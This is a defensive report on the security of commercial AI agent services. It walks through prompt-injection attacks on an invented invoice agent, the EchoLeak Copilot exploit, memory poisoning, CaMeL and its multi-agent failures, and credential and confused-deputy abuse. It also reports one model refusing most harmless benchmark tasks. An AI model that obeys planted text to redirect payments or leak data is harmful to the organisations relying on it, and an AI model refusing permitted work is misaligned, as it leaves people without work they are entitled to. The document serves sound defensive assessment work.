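# Security risks of AI agent services and how to assess their providers

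## What an AI agent service is and who controls its parts

An AI agent service is a commercial product in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through other software, using access the buyer grants. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The agent is the larger system around the model, which turns that text into actions. The provider is the company that sells or hosts the agent. The buyer is the organisation that buys it, connects it to its own systems and is responsible for its use.

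*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025. Thirteen were platforms for automating business workflows, twelve were chat applications that could use tools, and five worked mainly through a web browser or directly on a user's device.

Agents pose a security risk mainly because of the access they have. An agent that can schedule a payment can schedule the wrong one, because an attacker manipulated it or because it misjudged the task. Providers describe many safeguards against both, and a buyer has to work out which of those descriptions it can check rather than take on trust.

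The Australian Signals Directorate issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (the joint guidance) on 1 May 2026 with five other government agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, with separate advice for developers, vendors and operators of agents. In the terms above, the vendor is the provider and the operator is usually the buyer. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and an agent with access to payments may well exceed that limit.

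### One invoice, from email to payment

In this invented example, a company of 600 people receives about 1,200 supplier invoices a month. It wants an agent that reads supplier emails, matches invoices to orders and schedules payments. One morning a packaging supplier emails an invoice for €8,400.

The email's arrival is the trigger that automatically starts the agent. A program that the provider runs, often called the orchestration layer or scaffolding, then assembles a long text for the model. The text begins with instructions from the provider, such as how to format a request, and from the company, such as to pay only against an open order and to pass any mismatch to the accounts team. A list of tools follows, which are software functions the agent can call, each with a short description. The email and its attachment come last.

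The model processes all this and returns more text, in this case a request to look up the order number on the invoice. The model has no connection of its own to the order system, so the orchestration layer makes the call. It presents an access token, a credential that lets software act on an account without a password. The order system, one of the agent's data sources, returns a record of 12,000 boxes at 70 cents each. The orchestration layer adds the record to the text and sends it all back to the model.

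This loop repeats until the task is done. On the next pass, the model compares the invoice with the order. It can also use the agent's memory, which holds notes from earlier runs. One note records that this supplier delivers in two batches and invoices once. The amounts agree, so the model requests the payment tool. The orchestration layer uses a second token to schedule an €8,400 payment for the end of the month to the bank account in the company's supplier records.

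The agent has a model, instructions, tools, memory, data sources and credentials, and a program that runs the loop between them. The joint guidance lists nearly the same parts. The credentials set the outer limit on what can go wrong. Even a more capable model cannot pay anyone without the payment token. If the company also lets the agent edit supplier records, the same model can change where the money goes.

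### Who controls each part

The model developer trains the model and decides when to release new versions and withdraw old ones. The provider writes the orchestration layer and the standing instructions, chooses the model or offers a choice of models, and decides what the memory keeps and what the logs show. The makers of the connected tools, here the companies behind the order and payment systems, control what each tool does with a request and often the wording of its description. Many of these connections now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, 20 of the 30 agents supported it. The buyer grants the credentials, adds its own rules, chooses the mailbox and decides which actions need a person's approval.

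None of the four controls the email. The supplier wrote it, and anyone who knows the mailbox address could send another. The model therefore bases its next action partly on text that is not covered by any contract the buyer has signed.

Providers differ in how many of these parts they control themselves. Among the indexed agents, Staufer and colleagues found that only the frontier AI companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and Chinese developers ran their own proprietary models. Most of the others relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and nine agents let the user choose among models from different companies. OpenAI, for example, controls both the model and the scaffolding of its ChatGPT Agent and can see the setting in which the agent works. HubSpot, a business software company, builds its Breeze Agents on OpenAI's models. It controls the orchestration but leaves much of the agents'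 design to its customers, and it may have only a partial view of what they do with them.

If an agent makes a strange payment, an integrated provider can investigate it through the scaffolding and into the model. A provider that builds on another company's model can examine the model's input and output, but has to ask the developer about anything deeper. This does not make the integrated product safer, but it does mean that what the second provider tells a buyer about the model usually comes from the developer. A change of model can also alter the agent's behaviour while the provider's own code stays the same.

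Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed enterprise agent as a joint product in which neither side can fully see the other's contribution: the platform cannot anticipate every setting, and the business deploying the agent cannot inspect the underlying model. The six agencies also warn that connected tools may operate outside the boundary of the agent's monitoring. In the invoice example, the provider's log would show the request to the payment tool and the reply, but only the tool maker's own records, if it keeps them, would show what it did with the supplier's bank details in between.

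### How much the agent does alone

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, define autonomy by how far an agent's design lets it operate without its user. They separate this from capability, and also from the range of tools the agent has. An agent with nothing but a calculator can run unattended all day, while one with dozens of powerful tools can stop for permission at every step. Their five levels take their names from the role left to the user, who in the invoice case is a clerk in the accounts team:

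- Level 1, operator. The clerk runs the process and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as reading the total off a scanned invoice.
- Level 2, collaborator. The clerk and the agent plan together and divide the work, and the clerk can take over the agent's share at any time.
- Level 3, consultant. The agent leads and asks the clerk for preferences or expert knowledge. The clerk can comment and request changes but may have no way to take direct control.
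- Level 4, approver. The agent turns to the clerk only when it cannot continue alone, for instance because it lacks a password or because a consequential action needs a signature.
- Level 5, observer. The clerk can watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

These labels can be confused with an older practice of naming the machine's role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also sets out a scale on which "consultant" is level 2 and refers to the AI, which contributes only when a human calls on it. A provider that advertises a "consultant-level" agent could be using either meaning, and the two are very different.

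An agent can also run at a different level from the one a buyer sees while setting it up. Staufer and colleagues found that users of the workflow platforms in their index configure triggers, actions and limits by hand on a visual canvas, sometimes with an AI assistant working at level 1 or 2. Once live, the agents often operate at levels 3 to 5. A new email or a database change starts them, and they work without human involvement. The index names six products with this difference, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, Google Gemini Enterprise and OpenAI AgentKit. HubSpot's agents require approval for actions by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without it.

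During set-up, a person reads and corrects every step the agent proposes. When the supplier's email arrives at two in the morning, nobody is there, and the agent goes straight on to the payment unless someone has added an approval step. A demonstration in a meeting room shows the agent under supervision. The company can test it unsupervised by borrowing a step from the evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose, which begins with a run in which the user gives no help. The company can feed the agent test invoices in a copy of its systems, leave every question unanswered, and see whether a payment appears in the schedule.

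Approval steps offer little protection if people approve requests without checking them. Feng and colleagues ask how level 4 agents can avoid this "meaningless rubber stamping", and leave the question open. If the invented company required a signature for each of its 1,200 monthly invoices, its clerks would face about 60 requests every working day, nearly all for correct invoices. They would probably pay less attention to the sixtieth request than to the first.

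### What separates an agent from a chatbot and from ordinary automation

Companies automated invoice matching long before language models. A conventional program extracts the order number, compares two amounts and releases the payment if they match. If the email also contains a sentence asking for payment to a new account, a properly written program won't act on it, because no rule connects that text to the payment function. A chatbot does respond to the sentence and may repeat it to the clerk as if it were sound advice, but someone still has to act on the answer.

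An agent responds to natural language, as a chatbot does, and can also take actions, as other programs do. Text from a stranger can therefore affect money or data with no person in between. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, text that makes a model follow their instructions. The joint guidance gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

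The other difference is that an agent may handle identical inputs differently. A conventional program that handled an invoice correctly on Monday will do the same with an identical invoice on Tuesday, unless someone has changed its code or the data it consults. The six agencies attribute the variation in agents to chance in how models generate text, differences in the other text in the model's input, and changes in the surroundings from which the agent takes information. For example, a note that the agent saved on Monday can be enough to change its action on Tuesday.

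This limits what a buyer can learn from a successful trial. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent mishandles one invoice in 200 at random. A trial of 20 invoices would then have about a 90% chance of showing no errors, but the company would still have around six wrong results in a normal month.

Ordinary security practice still applies to agents. They run on servers, log in to accounts and send data over networks, and the agencies want organisations to manage them within their existing cyber security frameworks. The new risk is that an agent with a well-run account and correct permissions can still do harm by acting on a sentence somebody wrote.

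### Two lists of what can go wrong

The joint guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories. Security teams will also encounter a list of ten risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community under a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security resources. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list in December 2025, and OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies with contributing to it. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* briefly explains each entry and also promotes Microsoft's own products.

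The table pairs the two lists by subject. The pairing is approximate and unofficial, and several OWASP entries would also fit a second category.

| Category in the joint guidance | OWASP category | What the OWASP category means |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege: the agent has more access than its task needs, or someone else uses its identity | Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | Someone gains access or acts through permissions that the agent holds or has inherited |
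| Design and configuration: insecure choices at set-up leave openings | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) | A tool, plug-in or other outside component is malicious or compromised |
| Design and configuration | Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) | The agent writes or runs code that does something nobody intended |
| Behaviour: the agent acts in unexpected or harmful ways, with or without an attacker | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | Planted text turns the agent towards someone else's goal |
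| Behaviour | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| Behaviour | Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) | False material in memory or stored documents distorts later actions |
| Behaviour | Rogue Agents (ASI10) | An agent departs from its purpose and acts harmfully beyond its task |
| Structural: connections among agents, tools and data create or spread faults | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) | Attackers forge, intercept or alter messages between agents |
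| Structural | Cascading Failures (ASI08) | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems |
| Accountability: people cannot establish what caused an action or who answers for it | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) | People approve harmful actions or reveal secrets because they trust the agent too readily |

The last row, accountability, is the loosest fit. The agencies are concerned with fragmented logs, opaque decisions and long chains of delegation, but no OWASP category is mainly about untraceable actions. A provider that addresses all ten OWASP categories may therefore have said little about whether the buyer could work out afterwards how a bad payment was made.

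Terms also vary between documents. Both lists include "rogue agents", but the agencies class this as a structural risk in which a compromised agent spreads problems to others, while OWASP's entry also covers a single agent that drifts from its purpose. OWASP also uses a different name for its first category in its press release, "Agent Behavior Hijacking". When a buyer compares providers' documents, the ASI codes are a safer reference than the names.

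A single incident can fall under several rows. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) illustrates ASI09 with an assistant that reports a supplier payment as safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A false entry in the assistant's memory (ASI06) has influenced that check, and the finance operator approves a fraudulent payment.

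## Attacks hidden in the content an agent reads

Prompt injection can be direct, where the attacker types an instruction into the system, or indirect, where the attacker plants it in an email, web page or document and waits for an agent to read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. The applicant doesn't need an account on the recruiter's system or a stolen password.

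### Why a model follows a stranger's text

Suppose, in the invented company, that a fraudster copies the look of the packaging supplier's invoices and emails one to the accounts mailbox. The attachment contains a passage in white type on a white background, which a clerk would not see. The fraudster has worded it as a note from the finance department to whatever software processes the file, with new bank details for the supplier. The attack then runs through the same loop as an honest invoice:

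1. The orchestration layer extracts the text of the attachment, including the hidden passage, and adds it to the model's input.
2. The model receives this text and its standing instructions as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in which language models process text. A heading such as "supplier email begins here" also consists of tokens, and an attacker can imitate it.
3. The model computes a likely continuation of the whole sequence. Its training has made it good at continuing an instruction with the action that the instruction calls for, so the continuation may be a request to change the supplier's bank account.
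4. The orchestration layer receives a correctly formatted request, attaches the company's access token and passes it on. If the company has let the agent edit supplier records, the database accepts the change.

By the last step, the agent has become a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The fraudster could not have edited the record directly. All the conventional software in the chain has worked as intended.

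*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the problem to language models' ability to follow plain-language instructions. This makes them useful, but they will follow instructions from any source that reaches their input. A developer can add a rule telling the model to ignore commands in emails, but the rule is more text in the same sequence, and the model will follow it on some runs and not on others.

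Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", also distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Buyers should keep the two apart when they read a provider's claims, because resistance to jailbreaks is about dishonest users. In the example of the clerk in the accounts team, the user is honest and the attacker is a third party.

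### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the connected sources for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this process to steal company data with a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) presents the group's own findings, including several variants of the attack.

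The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. Copilot could later retrieve that email as background for an answer, which put the attacker's instructions in the same input as the company's internal material. The instructions led the model to write internal data into a link in its answer. According to *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), this was a reference-style link in Markdown, a notation for formatting text.

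A link can carry stolen data because a web address can contain almost any text, and the server at that address receives the text whenever a browser requests it. Somebody has to click an ordinary link before the data leaks, but no click is needed if software requests the address automatically. Willison notes that loading an image is enough to pass data out.

The employee did not have to open the email, click on anything or approve anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the exploit, describes it as "zero-click", or requiring no user interaction, and reports that it got past several of the defences around Copilot. The permission system did not stop it either, because Copilot draws on what the employee is entitled to see, which included all the data involved. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an outsider's text steers the model into using data that the outsider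 has no right to.

Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the patch to May 2025, about four months after the flaw was reported. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that Microsoft fixed it on its own side, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no attacker had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

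Willison lists Copilot among more than a dozen products in which researchers had found attacks of this kind, and notes that vendors usually fix them by closing the route through which the data leaves. This stops the theft, but the model remains just as likely to follow planted text. Customers also cannot see the fix. Copilot would have looked the same before and after the patch, so unless someone repeated the attack, customers had to take Microsoft's word that the flaw was fixed.

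### Planted text that stays in memory

If an agent keeps notes between sessions, an attacker can use a hidden passage in an email to plant a false note that outlasts the email, which is called memory poisoning. For example, the passage could lead the invoice agent to note that the packaging supplier's invoices do not need to match an order. The note triggers no payment that day, so a clerk who reviews the day's payments finds nothing odd. When a false invoice arrives three weeks later, it contains no hidden text for a mail filter to detect, and the orchestration layer adds the old note to the model's input as part of the agent's own records.

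OpenAI's guide for security managers, *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), warns that the harmful influence can persist across users as well as tasks, so an email to one clerk could affect the work of another. The guide recommends checking that stored context is isolated and reviewed, and that it cannot silently redirect sensitive actions. Saved conversations carry a similar risk. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that call other agents, points out that an earlier exchange may contain material derived from untrusted data and should therefore be kept out of later ones.

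A buyer can check part of this directly by asking to see the notes, delete them and trace each one to its source. If the agent doesn't record where its notes came from and the company later discovers that an email was malicious, nobody can find the notes that came from it.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. EchoLeak had all three, and so did GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to code stored on GitHub. An attacker could post instructions in a public issue, which is normally a bug report. An agent that read the issue could then open private code and use a pull request, a proposed change that others can see, to publish what it found.

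In that case, one connector supplied all three capabilities. A buyer can also combine them by accident, for example by adding a mail tool and later a web tool. Willison argues that vendors can do nothing to protect customers who mix tools this way. Removing any one of the three capabilities stops the theft. The outward channel is probably the hardest to find, because it may not be an obvious sending tool; in EchoLeak, it was the formatting of an answer.

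The trifecta describes theft of data. A fraudster who wants a payment redirected doesn't need to learn anything from the company, and no information has to leave it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the third item. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
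- [C] It can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record or a payment schedule.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. Meta asks for human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

The invoice agent has all three. Meta's options for an email assistant also apply here, though imperfectly. The company could remove A by accepting mail only from trusted senders, but a fraudster who has taken over a real supplier's account would still get through. It could remove B by running the agent in a test environment, but then the agent couldn't make real payments. The remaining option is to limit C. The agent could prepare payments, and the payment system could release them only if the account is already on file or a clerk has approved the payment.

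The rule has drawn objections, some of which Meta concedes. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a copy of the announcement dated four days after the original, describes a diagram in which every overlap of two properties is labelled "Safe". Meta's text does not support that label, because Meta warns that designs which satisfy the rule can still fail and says the rule is not meant to prevent spam, excessive privileges or the agent's own mistakes. An agent with properties A and C but no access to anything sensitive could still send nonsense to every customer whose address it found.

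Evoke Security (2025), a vendor with an interest in selling more protection, objects that human approval shifts the burden to users, who are known to fail at it. Meta itself notes that some users confirm warnings blindly and that human checks are disruptive or ineffective in some background processes. An invoice agent that starts at 2 a.m. is one example of such a process.

The rule counts properties within one session, so it can miss attacks that pass through an agent's memory. Suppose the agent reads supplier mail in a session without payment access and saves a note. In a later session, it reads no mail but loads the note and schedules payments. Each session complies on its own, but a stranger's text has reached the payment tool. Buyers of an agent with memory would do better to treat its stored notes as untrusted input unless they know the source.

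### Training the model and filtering its input

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions. *AgentSys* (2026) describes methods such as StruQ and SecAlign, which restructure the training data so that the model learns to follow instructions in a slot for the user and ignore commands in a separate slot for data. The model learns only a tendency, which a sufficiently unusual input can defeat. *AgentSys* also argues that getting better at following instructions makes a model more susceptible to planted ones.

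Recent models complicate that argument. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted every planted instruction in their tests without any further defence, while the older GPT-4.1 followed more than a third. They caution that this does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, since the benchmark may lack stronger, adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the defence.

Filters work on the text before the model reads it. Some remove or rewrite passages that look like instructions. Others keep the text but make its origin clearer. "Spotlighting" marks or encodes untrusted text, and "sandwich prompting" repeats the real task after it. A provider can add these filters to an existing product without retraining the model. But David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also advises buyers to beware of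 any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Willison is equally suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If each differently worded email had an independent 5% chance of passing such a filter, an attacker could send 50 of them for almost nothing and have a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a filter called the Sanitizer gave similar or better protection than competing defences, and that the median task used only about half as many input tokens as it did with an undefended agent. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and a set of planted attacks. The result supports using a filter to reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, but it does not establish any limit on the damage an attack can do if it gets through.

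### Separating the model that reads from the one that acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. It returns its results under labels, so the privileged model can have "summary 1" displayed without reading it. In the false invoice example, only the quarantined model would read the white text, and it cannot edit a supplier record.

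Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in this design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address. An attacker who has tampered with the notes can make it return a different one, and the privileged model then sends the document there. The assistant takes the actions the user wanted, but with a false address. A bank account number taken from an invoice would be vulnerable in the same way.

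CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is the DeepMind team's answer. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and tracks which values were derived from which others. Tags called capabilities record where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against security rules.

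For the invoice agent, a simplified plan might look like this:

```
email   = read_next_email()
invoice = quarantined_model("Extract order number and amount", email)
order   = find_order(invoice.order_number)

if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    schedule_payment(order.supplier_account, order.amount)
else:
    send_to_accounts_team(email)
```

The privileged model writes all of this from the company's instruction, before the system opens the email. The hidden passage cannot add a line that edits the supplier's record, because the model that writes the lines never reads the passage. A rule on the payment tool could also protect against false values by requiring that the account number come from the supplier records. If the plan mistakenly took the number from the invoice instead, the interpreter would trace it to the email and refuse the payment or ask a clerk.

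The email still determines which branch of the program runs. A fraudster who knew a genuine order number and amount could trigger a payment too early, though only to the real supplier. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and count it as permitted behaviour, since the attacker only chooses between two existing paths.

Users also have to write and maintain the rules, as the DeepMind team acknowledges. In the plan above, the system finds the order by using a number from the email, so even the supplier's account depends on data from a stranger. The company must decide whether the rules should treat a value found this way as trusted.

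Simpler designs can also use ordinary code to make the final decision. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a bug. The code repository contains planted instructions to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent has permission to propose a fix but not to merge it into the product, so the planted instructions can at most waste the agent's time.

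A buyer can test this kind of rule without inventing a clever attack. In a copy of its systems, it can use the agent's access token to request a payment to an unlisted account and see whether the payment system refuses. If the system refuses, the wording of the planted text no longer matters for that harm.

### Where CaMeL's protection has failed

CaMeL's designers built it for a single agent, but many agent services use several. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the consequence in 2026 with a test system of three agents, each running CaMeL without additional security rules. An orchestrator took the user's request, a second agent queried a database, and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

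The first two agents kept to their plans. The orchestrator then put the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as if it came from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted text and added a step to email the outside address. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data became trusted by passing from one agent to another. They also prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy of agents is vulnerable if even one tool returns untrusted content.

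The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning model receives only the instructions. It stopped the few attacks that had succeeded against individually protected agents in the benchmark. But it inherits a weakness from the original interpreter, which can fail to track indirect influence. If a program sets a value only when an email contains a certain word, the value depends on the email, but the interpreter may still label the value as trusted.

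Partial copies of CaMeL may protect much less. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a "CaMeL-style" rule layer on agents that run shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer. The layer derived a policy from the user's request alone and checked commands against that policy, but it left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. It did not measurably reduce successful attacks. Of the defences added in that round of tests, only a specially trained model did. *INFUSE* limits the finding to its own adaptations, so it does not refute CaMeL. But if a provider's brochure mentions CaMeL, a buyer has reason to ask which parts of the design the provider has built.

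### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how much ordinary work agents finish under these restrictions. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator and ran the 97 ordinary tasks without attacks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
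| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

CaMeL reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.5 finished from 84 to 71, and GPT-4.1 finished about half as many tasks with it as without it. The margins of error range from about 5 to 10 percentage points. Claude Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles an attack. On the 45 tasks it did not refuse, CaMeL lowered its completion rate from 91.1% to 84.4%. The researchers had configured no security rules, so these declines mostly reflect the effect of planning in advance. Rules that block or delay actions could reduce completion further.

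They conclude that stronger models tend to cope better with the restrictions. Their other benchmark, a set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, only partly supports this. GPT-5.5 lost about 5 percentage points there, but Claude Fable 5 lost 21, more than the older GPT-4.1 did.

Most of the failures arose because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. For example, a supplier's email might mention a credit note that the company should deduct. An ordinary agent can look for the credit note, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already contains a branch for credit notes. The researchers also saw agents fail to find the requested data and return figures for a nearby period or a different machine, after which the fixed program continued without correcting the error.

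CaMeL showed larger drawbacks in other measurements. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the original AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw finished 59. Because a competitor adapted CaMeL for this test, the result may understate its performance. *Indirect Prompt Injections* tested CaMeL with GPT-4o, an older model, and found that it needed about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median task.

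These averages cover varied office work, and invoice matching is much more repetitive. The plan is nearly the same for all 1,200 invoices a month, so an engineer could write it once, have a colleague review it and use the model only to read the documents. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that also trades flexibility for security, with designs that prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. The invented company would lose little from such limits because it wants the agent for a single task, while a provider that sells one general assistant for every department would lose more.

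### Whether the flaw can ever be removed

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types text into a web form and a database executes it as a command. David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests a similar fix. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. Current language models have no such separation, because they only predict the next token from the text so far. Training, filtering and marking are attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the models lack.

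He therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. He describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and asks designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already at the core of many websites, and it took a decade of breaches to bring in safer defaults.

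AI developers have largely accepted the diagnosis, though they were not replying directly to the NCSC in the statements cited here. Meta had already called prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" in October 2025. The DeepMind team wrote that CaMeL does not fully solve the problem. In its guide, published eight months after David C's article, OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence and advises companies to assume that anything an agent retrieves is untrusted. It also says that controls on an agent's actions must keep working even when the agent is mistaken or misaligned.

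The remaining disagreement is about how long this will last. Meta offers its rule as a stopgap until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, which implies that this may happen. David C doubts it will, at least for models built as they are now. GPT-5.5's clean result gives Meta's position some support. But Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested.

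David C recommends designing agents around a principle that emerged from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Read strictly, this means the model that reads suppliers' emails should not be allowed to schedule payments from the company's account, because the suppliers are not allowed to. The model could extract the order number and the amount, and a separate program without a language model would check them against the order and release the money if they match.

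## Attacks through credentials, permissions and connected tools

Prompt injection gets the model to make a harmful request. An attacker who steals the agent's access token can make that request directly, without going through the model, and an attacker who controls a connected tool can change what a legitimate request does. The damage depends on how much authority the buyer has given the agent. How soon anyone notices the attack depends partly on whose identity the logs record.

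### Whose name the agent acts under

The invented company could give its invoice agent access to the payment system in several ways. A clerk could give the agent her password. She could instead approve its access through OAuth, an open standard that lets the payment system issue the agent a token, so she doesn't have to share her password. The company could also have the agent use a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person and which two older programs already share. Or it could create a new identity for the agent alone.

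All of these would get the €8,400 invoice paid. They differ in what the company can find out and do afterwards:

| How the agent gets access | Who appears to have made a payment at 2 a.m. | How the company cuts the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's password | The clerk | Change her password and end any open sessions |
| A token the clerk approved | The clerk, plus the agent if the system records which application used the token | Revoke the token |
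| A shared service account | The account, which could mean any of three programs | Replace the credential, then update the two other programs |
| Its own identity | The agent | Disable that identity |
| Its own identity, with the clerk's attached | The agent, acting for the clerk | Disable the agent's identity |

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. According to the post, this destroys non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so that they cannot later deny it. Financial transactions are one of the post's two examples of where this matters most. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under her user account causes the same problem, even if she never typed a password into it.

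In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends giving every agent its own identity. That identity is enough when the agent does a job for the business, such as matching all supplier invoices. When it does a task for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both are allowed to do. For example, if a clerk asks the agent to look up an employee's expense claim, it shouldn't show her a claim she couldn't open herself.

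An agent with its own identity can still obtain a user's credentials. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user for more information partway through a task, and NIST points out that the agent could use it to ask for a password. The protocol warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a user who sees the request in a familiar window may not know that.

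A buyer can check a provider's claims about identity by having the agent schedule a test payment and then reading the entry in the buyer's own payment system log. That log is much less useful if it shows only the clerk's name. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* explains that with a hosted agent, the provider holds the record of the agent's steps, while the customer holds the logs of the systems it acted on. The article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and the receiving system's log as the evidence.

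### The confused deputy in the purchasing department

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate the confused deputy with an imagined procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files to avoid delays, and reviews these permissions once, when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and, through carefully worded requests, uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

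The payment system in this case may be working as designed. It can correctly verify that the request comes from the procurement agent and that the agent is authorized to approve payments. But the request carries only the agent's identity, so the system cannot trace the payment to the attacker. The log then shows a routine action by a trusted agent, which delays detection.

An attacker may not need to compromise anything. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, using its write access to delete logs that the insider could not have deleted.

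Thakker's rule would stop this insider, since the agent could delete the logs only if the person asking could delete them too. It does less for the invoice agent, because a fraudster who emails a false invoice has no account in the company's systems and so no permissions to compare with the agent's. The payment system has to check the payment itself, for example by rejecting payments to any bank account not already on file.

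### Permissions that nobody checks again

A program can check its permissions when it starts and then reuse the result. This is faster than checking every time and does little harm in a program that runs for a minute. But an agent may run for weeks, and its permissions or surroundings can change after the check.

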